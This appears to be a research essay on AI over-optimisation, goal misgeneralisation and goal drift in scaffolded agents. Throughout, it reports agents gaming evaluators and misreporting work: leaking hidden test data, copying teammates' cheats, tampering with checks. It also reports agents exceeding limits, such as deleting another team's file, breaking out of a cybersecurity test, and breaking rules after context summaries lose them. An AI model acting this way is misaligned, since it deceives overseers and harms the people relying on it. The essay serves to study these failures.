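The remaining flaw let hidden test data reach the candidates. The task was to balance a computing load without knowing the next workload. The evaluator returned whatever a candidate printed and used the same workloads every time. Some candidates printed the workloads they received, and later candidates contained answers prepared for those workloads. This raised the best score from 0.153 to 0.201.

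Best-of-n could not have exploited that last flaw, because its samples are independent of one another. Exploiting it requires a loop that passes information from one candidate to the next. The whole-loop view predicts this difference between kinds of search better than a division into search and training does.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues corrected the evaluators by checking each output against the original data, running candidates separately from the scoring code, and withholding private data and printed text. The table shows the scores on the signal task before and after the correction. All five systems used Claude Opus 4.6 and at most 100 candidates.

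| System | Original evaluator | Corrected evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 0.642 | 0.729 |
| EvoX | 0.731 | 0.729 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.817 | 0.764 |
| CORAL | 0.823 | 0.779 |
| AgentDiscover | 0.926 | 0.795 |

AgentDiscover's original score is that of the two-point output, and the researchers excluded the original scores from their comparisons. The table is weak evidence that an agent in charge of its own search over-optimises more than a fixed loop does. It has only one run per system and evaluator, and the original scores of the other four systems came from an earlier publication.

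The corrected evaluator is still a flawed proxy. It rewards smoothness, but the true signal has bends, so an output that is too smooth can outscore a perfect one. All five systems did score above 0.727. The highest-scoring output on this task may therefore be the smoothest rather than the most accurate. The researchers left this part of the evaluator unchanged to keep their results comparable with earlier ones.

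### Agents that cheat

A loop's memory can also spread ways of exploiting the evaluator. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions, and cheating meant getting past an automated check without properly doing the task. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat from a teammate, 94% cheated.

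Rejecting cheats did little to stop agents copying them. When Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, most agents copied it even if the label said "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These experiments changed what the agents saw but kept the models the same, so they are strong evidence that the contents of a loop's memory affect over-optimisation. They also suggest a danger in systems like FunSearch. A program that exploits the evaluator gets a high score, so the outer loop keeps it and shows it to the model as an example to build on. Developers who discover such a program should correct the evaluator and also remove the program from the database.

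Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of 20 models as agents on ordinary tasks. It measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The uncertainty is considerable, and Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be explained by intervals of that width.

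If every model ran in the same outer loop with the same tools, the whole gap lies within one class of system and comes from differences between the models. If the scaffolds varied, they may account for some of it. The tracker's overview doesn't say whether they did. Either way, a buyer can learn very little from the label "language-model agent" about how often a system will cheat.

The test also covers more than over-optimisation. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. That agent reached a measurable target in a way that went against what people wanted, but other cases count as cheating because the agent crossed a boundary, whether or not any score improved.

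Measured cheating rates also depend on the detector. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules forbid. An automated monitor reads the model's full reasoning and actions. Because the monitor can miss cases, the institute treats its results as lower bounds. A model that cheats more subtly could therefore appear to cheat less than it does.

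METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that agents which had broken out of a cybersecurity test seemed to be trying mainly to learn how it scored them. This goes beyond exploiting a scoring method they already understood.

### Which variables predict over-optimisation

Evaluator quality is the factor with the best experimental support, because Gao and colleagues varied it while holding the optimised model fixed. Larger proxy evaluators had smaller values of β under both methods, so the gold score peaked higher. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the proxies substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not.

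Part of the shortfall comes from simple noise. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the share of a proxy gain that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

When the true score and the noise have equal variance, half of every gain in the measured score is a gain in the true score. The true score keeps rising under this kind of noise, so it can fall only if the errors get worse in the region optimisation reaches.

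Developers can reduce those errors by collecting new judgements during training and updating the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score, or about 1.39βd for four rounds. The calculation assumes α and β stay the same from round to round, and it must fail for very large k, since otherwise the gain would have no limit.

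The next factor is the amount of selection. In the experiments, more samples or more training steps eventually made results worse. In the example with one worthless answer in 1,000, the win rate was 94% or 1% depending on the amount of selection. A better evaluator can withstand more selection, so whether a given number of samples is safe depends on the evaluator.

The size of the optimised model mattered little. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger model started from better answers and gained less. This result may not hold for current agents. A model that only writes answers for a reward model cannot study the reward model, whereas AgentDiscover's agent could experiment and found flaws that several research groups had overlooked.

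Access to the evaluator therefore deserves separate attention. It includes whether a candidate can reach the scoring code, how much detail comes back with the score, and whether later candidates can use that detail. Correcting AgentDiscover's evaluators removed the exploits without changing the model or the search, which is good evidence that access matters. Training can have the same problem, because reinforcement learning will reward a policy for altering its score if the training environment allows it.

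Training history probably matters too, but its effect is harder to isolate. The spread in the Gray Swan results suggests that training affects cheating, unless differences between the scaffolds explain it. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 frontier models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that checks the result. At least one model never took them, so a system won't necessarily use an exploit that is available. A convincing test would train only one of two copies of a model in environments with exploitable evaluators, then run both in the same loop.

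Once these variables are known, a system's class adds little to a prediction of how much it will over-optimise. Adding search to a trained policy tends to increase over-optimisation, as it did for the simulated robots, because the search selects further for high scores on the same measure. But replacing training with search need not increase it. With the illustrative coefficients used earlier, best-of-10 raises the gold score by 0.90 and is still well short of its peak. A policy trained until its KL divergence reaches 625 scores 1.09 below the starting model, even though it answers without searching.

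## Which systems carry their skill and their goal into new situations?

Over-optimisation can spoil results even on familiar problems, but in new situations a system may also lose the skill it had in training, or keep the skill and use it for a goal its developers didn't intend. Millidge predicted that a direct optimiser could depart from its past behaviour by any amount, while a trained policy would stay close to its training data. If so, systems that search should keep their skill more often in unfamiliar settings. They won't necessarily keep the intended goal, because a search optimises only the objective it uses.

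### Trading training for search in Hex

On familiar problems, developers can get the same skill from computation during training or from search when the system runs. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. An existing program plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 by 9, so Jones could measure how far each agent fell short of perfect play. Jones also varied the size of the search tree at each move from one position to 512.

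On the 9-by-9 board, an agent given ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. An agent that had to examine 300 positions per move would then need only about 20. This trade-off holds until the search examines a single position and the move comes straight from the network's output. The result surprised Jones, who had thought of computation during play as much less demanding than computation in training and hadn't expected one to replace the other so easily. Jones's later explanation was that a search has to improve only one move, while training has to improve play in every position.

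*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength also rises predictably with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. But Jones's agents played on the same size of board they were trained on, so the experiment doesn't show whether search and training are equally good in new situations.

### Planners in unfamiliar levels

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns its own model of a game and runs tree search on that model. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues switched off parts of this search in eight tasks, including Go, Sokoban and simulated robots. They scored each version on a scale from 0% for an untrained policy to 100% for the full system. A version that looked only one step ahead in training and didn't search in testing scored 46.7%, while one that used the full search in training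 but not in testing scored 90.3%. The trained policy therefore kept most of the benefit of search without searching in testing, although Go and one of the robot tasks still depended on it.

They then trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game and tested them on mazes of a different kind. With the learned model, searching up to 125 positions per move helped very slightly, and searching more made play sharply worse. Searching with an exact simulator instead helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But performance levelled off well below that of agents trained on the new kind of maze, and it was falling by the time the search reached 3,125 positions per move.

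The simulator predicted every consequence correctly, so the remaining errors came from the learned policy and value function. In another test, the researchers replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every move, including those the policy rates as bad. In Sokoban, this did far worse than the policy alone, even with the exact simulator. The researchers think the value function was unreliable for moves the policy rarely made, so the wider search kept finding moves that the value function overrated.

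*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) compared MuZero with a model-free agent that shared its code and network architecture. Both trained on 500 levels of each of 16 video games, then played new levels. On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), MuZero averaged 0.50 and the model-free agent 0.36. The model-free agent scored 0.45 when it also learned a model but didn't plan with it, so learning to predict accounted for about two-thirds of MuZero's advantage. When MuZero was also trained to predict its own future internal states, its score rose to 0.64, a larger gain than planning gave.

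They also tested the two agents on a simulated robot arm, where the new tasks had new objectives, such as pushing an object instead of picking it up.

| Success rate on robot tasks | Model-free agent | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% |
| New tasks, after training on 10 | 6.8% | 26.5% |
| 45 training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% |
| New tasks, after training on 45 | 10.8% | 17.7% |

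MuZero did better on the new tasks but still failed at least 73% of the time. It had to plan with reward estimates learned from the old tasks, so some failures may reflect the wrong objective rather than a lack of skill. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of search at run time, because MuZero used search in training too.

A policy without built-in search can also do well on new levels, as the agent in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) did even though it trained on small sets of levels. In Sokoban, the agent solved considerably more problems when it had extra time before its first move.

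*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) gives another reason not to expect too much from planning. A world model's prediction error fell by a factor of 3.4 as its training data grew from 25 to 400 episodes, but the reward its planner earned did not measurably change. Different kinds of world model also earned equivalent rewards despite differing in accuracy, even when the researchers replaced the planner with a policy trained inside the model.

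Agents trained from scratch on a few games are weak evidence about reasoning models and scaffolded systems, which start from much broader training. Agrawal and colleagues' loop wrote a program for ARC-AGI puzzles that is more relevant, since each puzzle has its own rule to infer and the program greatly raised the model's score. But the loop had already rewritten the program many times, so we can't credit the whole gain to work done after a puzzle appeared.

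### Attacks on KataGo

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, combines tree search with a network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other networks solely to beat it. Each attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

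The first attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then prohibited such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new test. A second attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This attacker loses to human amateurs, so its wins don't come from playing Go well. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

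Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was adding ring positions to KataGo's training games, which its developer had already begun to do. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses in KataGo and KataGo trained against it. For the third, they built a Go program that uses a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's. The table gives results for ring attacks. "Visits" are the steps of tree search per move, and the first four rows use the same attacker.

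| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | No search | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
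| KataGo after nine rounds, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Search made KataGo harder to beat, but not reliably. The results for 1 million and 10 million visits come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large to be. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. After the nine rounds of training, more search almost entirely defeated the new attacker but not the last attacker in the series.

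Search can fail here because KataGo can't follow most lines of play to the end of the game. It stops partway and uses the network's estimate of the chance of winning. In the games it lost, that estimate was typically above 99% until shortly before the end, and often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Suppose the capture is ten moves away and the network gives every earlier position a 99% chance of winning. A search that stops after eight moves then gets 99% for every option, including the ones that lose the ring.

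Even after a search finds the capture, its estimate may stay high at first, because tree search averages its results. If 1% of the positions it evaluates come after the capture and score 0, the average is still about 98%. More search helps because the program can follow the attacker's winning replies more often, which lowers the average. But the computation needed grows quickly with depth. With ten plausible moves per turn, there are 10 million lines of play seven moves long. KataGo examines far fewer by concentrating on moves to which its network assigns a high probability, so it may hardly explore a saving move with a low probability.

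The vision transformer's losses suggest that the weakness doesn't come from KataGo's particular type of network. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that practises only against itself may never meet the positions that would expose its mistake, because its opponent reasons the same way. Training on known attacks protected KataGo against those attacks but didn't give it a general understanding of rings. The researchers also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it worked less well against deeper search.

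KataGo's defeats are failures of skill, since the program was still optimising for a win. They are evidence against the prediction that direct optimisers adapt to anything, at least for planners that depend on learned estimates. Search with random play-outs does not need these estimates, but in the board-game study it played chess far worse than the trained model alone.

### CoinRun step by step

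In CoinRun, the agent's skill carried over to new situations, but the goal of reaching the coin did not. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent 10 points for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. Because the coin always lay against the right-hand wall in training, going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward in every level. The difference appeared only when the researchers moved the coin and the agent usually ran past it.

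An agent can collect the coin without aiming for it, because the coin is often in the way, so the trained agent needs to be compared with a baseline agent that can't see the coin. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels and the baseline agent in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was less likely to die or get stuck.

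Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's actor, which chooses moves, and its critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the actor. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. It gave much higher values at the end of a level, and the coin made no detectable difference. They then let the agent walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the actor went straight through in all 114 cases. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor to move right, instead of learning to seek the coin.

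Other tasks produced the same kind of failure. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and had trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of the keys.

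Shah and colleagues found similar failures in other settings. They gave Gopher, a language model, ten examples in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before doing a sum. When they asked for 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples were in the prompt, so this task involved no reinforcement learning or other change to the model's weights.

In another test, an agent collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained in 100-step episodes had experienced levels without monsters and didn't make this mistake.

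A system's growing skill can also create the new situation. One of Shah and colleagues' agents earned rewards for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While it was unskilled, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it could clear the whole forest, it did, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to chop less.

Both teams point out that none of these failures requires a search inside the network. The failures are therefore evidence that a system can pursue the wrong goal without search. But Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so we can't tell from the experiments how common it is.

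Varied training helps, and in CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a method that could make better use of such rare levels by seeking out the levels with the highest regret, which is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score. If the coin is out of place in one level in 10,000 and ignoring it loses 10 points, the average loss is only 0.001 points, so ordinary training does little to correct the mistake. The regret-based method would keep returning to the levels where the agent loses all 10. The paper also examines the policies that still scored poorly, and its results suggest that these policies had kept their skill and were pursuing a proxy goal.

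### Would a planner make the same mistake?

No known experiment has trained a planner and a policy on the same ambiguous task and compared their goals, so what follows rests mostly on argument.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a planner with two learned parts. A transition model predicts the result of each action, and a reward model scores the predicted states. Improving the transition model should reduce failures of skill, but if the reward model favours the wrong outcome, the planner will reach that outcome more reliably. Suppose the planner aims for the right-hand wall instead of the coin, and its plans succeed 60% of the time. Better predictions might raise this to 90% without making the planner any more likely to seek the coin.

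A planner that chose moves by the CoinRun critic's values would probably go to the wall and stay there, while the actor ran straight through. Both would ignore the coin. A planner with a reward model might do better, because the agent gets the reward only when it touches the coin. But in training the agent touches the coin only beside the wall, so the reward model could learn to reward the wall too.

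*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses older work on Atari games in which learned reward functions misdirected agents by rewarding states that usually come before success. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely because the learned function kept rewarding it. These agents were trained policies, but a planner using the same function would have the same incentive to stay on the ladder.

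Planning may offer an extra chance to catch a bad goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses planners that propose targets and judge them with a learned estimator. The estimator can reject some targets that have generalised wrongly, which the paper argues reduces goal misgeneralisation. This check seems most useful for targets the agent can't reach. The wall in CoinRun is easy to reach, so a check on feasibility alone wouldn't reject it.

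By contrast, a planner that received the true reward from the game's code would find the coin wherever the researchers put it, given an accurate simulator and enough search. Millidge's prediction seems right for this planner, whose advantage comes from using a correct objective at run time. Developers can write such an objective for CoinRun but not for most of the work they want from AI systems, and a planner with a learned objective loses much of that advantage.

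### What a decisive experiment would compare

CoinRun would be a good place to test this. Researchers would hold fixed the training levels, the reward, the network architecture and what the agent can see, and compare four systems:

- the trained policy on its own;
- a planner that uses the critic trained with that policy;
- a planner that uses a reward model learned from the same levels;
- a planner that receives the true reward from the game's code.

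The planners would all use an exact simulator at first, so that mistakes about the consequences of actions couldn't be confused with mistakes about the goal. The researchers would vary the amount of search and the share of training levels in which the coin is out of place. They would test skill by changing the obstacles and leaving the coin in its usual position, and separately test the goal by moving the coin and keeping the obstacles familiar.

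Each system would need its own invisible-coin baseline, because a planner that survives longer will hit more coins by accident. The test would also need about 2,400 levels per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of four percentage points when success rates are near 55%.

If search itself preserves the goal, the planners with learned objectives should seek the moved coin more often than the policy. If the source of the objective matters more than search, only the planner with the true reward should seek the coin reliably, and more search should make the other planners go to the wrong place more often.

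Researchers could also test the timing view directly by training a new policy to copy the planner that uses the true reward, on only levels where the coin is beside the wall. If the planner then fetched a moved coin but the copy ran past it, turning the search into a trained policy would have preserved the skill but not the goal.

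## Where is the goal held, and does it last?

The place where a system keeps its objective also affects how long the objective lasts. In a scaffolded system there are four such places:

- The model's weights contain the tendencies that training produced, such as a preference for secure code.
- The prompt and running context contain the instructions and everything that has happened since, including the model's own earlier replies.
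- Stored memory contains notes and past results that the system can look up later.
- The evaluator and outer loop contain the standard that decides which outputs survive.

An agent's prompt, evaluator, memory and trained weights can hold different goals. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to speed up a program without changing what it does. The prompt states that goal, but the evaluator measures only running time. The agent's memory contains a note that the tests are slow and best skipped, and training has left the model inclined to add security checks, which slow the program down. All four influence the agent, so the company can't predict what it will do from the prompt alone.

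| Place | What can change it | Who can inspect it | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, which some systems carry out during a run | Researchers with access to the network, and only in part | Retrain the model |
| Prompt and context | Every new message, tool result or summary | Anyone who can read the logs | Restate or edit the instruction |
| Stored memory | The agent, other agents or users, depending on who may write to it | Anyone who can read the files | Edit or delete the entry |
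| Evaluator and outer loop | Developers, and the agent if it can reach the code | Anyone who can read the code | Edit the code |

The last row assumes that the evaluator is ordinary code. If the evaluator is a reward model instead, its standard is stored in its own weights, which are as hard to read as any other network's.

An agent can also change what it will later read about its goal. In Li and colleagues' ReASearch, the agent summarises its context when the context grows too long and writes a lessons file, so a misunderstanding can carry over into later decisions. Farahbakhsh and colleagues steer AgentDiscover's agent more closely. After every submission, the server sends the agent its score and the number of candidates left, because an agent with a long context is more likely to lose track of its task. The server also checks what the agent writes to memory, but a correctly formatted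 lesson can still be wrong.

### The argument from readable goals

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* that scaffolded systems are safer because people can write and read the systems' goals in ordinary language. Their "language agents" call a language model repeatedly and keep their beliefs, desires and plans as sentences in files. The main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each agent starts with a written backstory and records what it observes. The model rates the importance of these memories and uses them to plan the agent's next day. One resident woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking neighbours for their votes.

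Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design helps with three problems. The first is the difficulty of turning a goal into a formula. Researchers once rewarded a robot for the height of the underside of a red Lego brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one, but it learned to flip the brick over. People could tell a language agent to stack the bricks, and its model would not treat flipping one as stacking. The second problem is goal misgeneralisation. An agent that has read that keys are only a means of opening chests should stop collecting them once it has enough. The third is that people can't tell what goal a neural network is pursuing, but they could read a language agent's plan and stop it.

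They apply this to an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, which implies about a 10% chance that humans would catastrophically lose control of human-level AI if someone built it. The estimate multiplies four probabilities. If language agents cut two of these tenfold and halve a third, the result falls to 0.05%, and with smaller reductions it falls to 1.9%. The result depends heavily on the size of the reductions, which nobody has measured.

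One reply is that a written goal has no effect until a model interprets it. The outer loop matters too, since it could reverse the goal's effect by pasting it under the heading "things to avoid". A reader of the version Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted online asked how much of a person's beliefs and desires text can capture, and what would happen if the world changed so much that the model lacked the concepts to reason about it. In the published paper, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a seabed mining machine that discovers intelligent life, harms it by mining, and can't contact its operators. They accept that a language agent might carry on mining, but answer that a human might too, and that the agent's reasons would probably still be readable. But nobody is in contact with the machine to read them, so the safety benefit would have to come from an automatic monitor on board.

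A second reply is that training may have given the model goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that the model doesn't know its outputs control an agent and that its weights don't change during a run. To pursue a long-term plan, it would have to leave notes in the agent's memory, where people could find them. Their answer was reasonable for Smallville but doesn't describe many current agents. AgentDiscover's agent reads instructions that describe its task, and PACEvolve++ updates weights during a run. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest having another model grade each plan for danger, or acting only when ten copies of the model agree. The grader seems more useful, because ten copies would share any tendency that training had produced.

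Yum objects that agents that are easy to align are also easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns but points out that the paper's central claim is about catastrophes in which humans lose control.

### How far agents drift under pressure

A trained tendency can compete with a written goal even when the agent has no secret plan. Several experiments give an agent a goal in its prompt and then place it in surroundings that push it towards a different one. Arike and colleagues and Menon and colleagues used the simulated investment fund. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), coding agents completed 12 tasks in random order under a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, while comments in the code contained arguments for the opposite value.

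| Study | Goal in the prompt | Competing pressure | Steps | Models | Measured drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues | Profit | News and emails favouring low emissions | 30 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| Arike and colleagues | Low emissions | News and emails favouring profit | 30 | The same four | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| Menon and colleagues | Profit, in a more explicit prompt | News and emails favouring low emissions | 30 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B, GPT-4o mini | About 0, except for GPT-4o mini |
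| Saebo and colleagues | Speed over security | Code comments favouring security | 12 | GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | GPT-5 mini broke the rule in every run by step 9, the others rarely |

All of these models are now old. The wording of the prompt explains part of the difference between the two fund studies. When Arike and colleagues told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other, most of the drift disappeared. But GPT-4o mini still drifted under Menon and colleagues' explicit prompt, so the newer models were also better at keeping the goal.

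Agents did worse when they had to switch goals than when they had to keep one. In another test, Arike and colleagues told agents to maximise profit until the fund passed a threshold and then to minimise emissions for the last ten steps. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks in 240 runs, even after a profit phase of 64 steps. Its only fault, in the hardest versions, was a slight failure to sell the old ones. Failing to sell was also the more common fault in the other models.

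To find out why agents drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower, so length alone doesn't explain it. They then kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of these replies. This suggests agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. The evidence is weak, because most of the correlations with drift in the original test weren't statistically significant.

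Saebo and colleagues found that drift depended on the direction of the pressure. GPT-5 mini abandoned speed for security but drifted little from security towards speed. Comments about lost accuracy led Grok Code Fast 1 to send out user records without the anonymisation its prompt required. In each case the rule remained readable in the system prompt, which supports the reply that training leaves models with other tendencies. Some of the violations may have been good judgement, since one rule required the agent to write passwords into the source code. The programs were small, and the tasks forced a choice between two options.

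### What summaries and handovers lose

A written goal can also be lost through compaction. When a run fills the model's context, the outer loop usually replaces the older messages with a summary, which may omit the goal.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often seven models broke rules before and after their history was summarised. In one scenario, a rule forbids emailing anyone outside the company, and the agent correctly refuses to send a contract to an outside lawyer. After a lot of other work, the outer loop summarises the history and leaves out the rule. When the agent receives the same request again, it sends the contract. Across nine scenarios, no model broke a rule that was still in its full context, but after one summary the models broke rules in 30% of runs.

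Chen also put the same rules in different places, using three of the models and the five scenarios with company-specific rules.

| Where the rule was | Rise in violations after a summary |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 percentage points |
| User's standing instruction | 50 |
| Memory entry | 45 |
| Output of a tool | 33 |

Rules in the system message lasted best because the outer loop didn't summarise it. That advantage would disappear if a loop summarised everything. Rules held in the weights also lasted well. In the main experiment, violations rose by 50 points for company-specific rules but by only 6 for rules that training already supports, such as not revealing a customer's social security number.

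The violation rate depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. It ranged from 7% to 13% across three agent models when GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, and from 33% to 93% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failure. The wide range with DeepSeek-V4-Flash suggests that the agent matters too, though each figure comes from only 15 runs.

Summarising an agent's context is harmless in these tests if the summary keeps the limits on what the agent can do. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compares three versions of the same situation. No agents went out of control when they had the full context or a summary that included the limits, but 87% did when the summary omitted them. The test used domains chosen as "high-yield", so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

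Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied much longer tasks. Their agents had to rebuild a program from its behaviour and documentation under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping or adapting the original's code. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The loss grows because each summary draws on the previous one, and nothing puts a missing rule back. Although the instructions for writing the summary asked for constraints to persist, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out only 0.51.

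Summaries preserved the goal of the task much better than the rules about how to do it. In 44 real coding sessions, they lost 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can work out what it is building from its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. A benchmark that scores only the finished product can therefore miss the loss of these rules. When Salle and colleagues made two of the newer models summarise more often, the models' task scores barely changed.

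The study doesn't show that lost rules caused cheating, because in its runs the cheating began before the first summary. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also have little reason to repeat it in a summary. Evidence that losing a rule changes behaviour comes from the shorter, controlled tests, such as Chen's.

Even an accurate summary can change how an agent behaves. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary is a new text in a different voice, which can alter what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), researchers sampled 24 possible next actions from each version of the context at the same point in a task. Agents with a summary more often kept working when they should have stopped. The experiment didn't show whether the summary lacked the necessary information or the agent used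 it badly.

Passing on the full record has a different risk, which is that the next model may continue the previous one's drift. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift from its goal for 30 steps, then had other models take over for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had kept to the goal in their own runs, but they continued the drift when they took over. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. Most models recovered in a similar test where agents had to decide the order of patients in an emergency room, so the effect depends on the task.

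Menon and colleagues also tested whether an operator can correct the goal by editing the prompt. After the models had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions and left the rest of the record unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned before answering. Without such reasoning, Sonnet consistently kept pursuing profit, and so did Qwen3. Editing the prompt may therefore fail to correct the goal if the rest of the context still points to the old one.

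### What a small risk per step adds up to

Suppose an agent keeps its goal at each step with probability 0.999 and never recovers a lost goal by itself. The chance that it still has the goal after n steps is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 0.90 after 100 steps and about 0.37 after 1,000.

If a check every 100 steps always restores the goal, the chance of being off-goal rises from zero after each check to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, just before the next. It averages about 5%, however long the run. But the check doesn't prevent drift, so the agent still has a 63% chance of going off-goal at some point in 1,000 steps. That may be acceptable if a mistake can be fixed by rewriting some code, but not if the mistake is sending a confidential contract.

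Short tests provide little evidence about risks this small. Menon and colleagues ran each model ten times for 30 steps, or 300 steps in all. If a model had a 0.999 probability of keeping its goal at each step, all ten runs would be free of drift 74% of the time. At 0.99, this would still happen about 5% of the time, even though such a model would almost certainly lose its goal within 1,000 steps.

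The calculation assumes that each step carries the same risk, independently of what came before. Real drift may break this assumption in several ways.

The risk of going off-goal can grow during a run. If agents copy their earlier behaviour, each off-goal step makes another more likely and recovery harder. GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose from 0% at the start to 100% by the ninth task. If the risk had been constant and high enough to produce that result, some runs would probably have failed at the first task.

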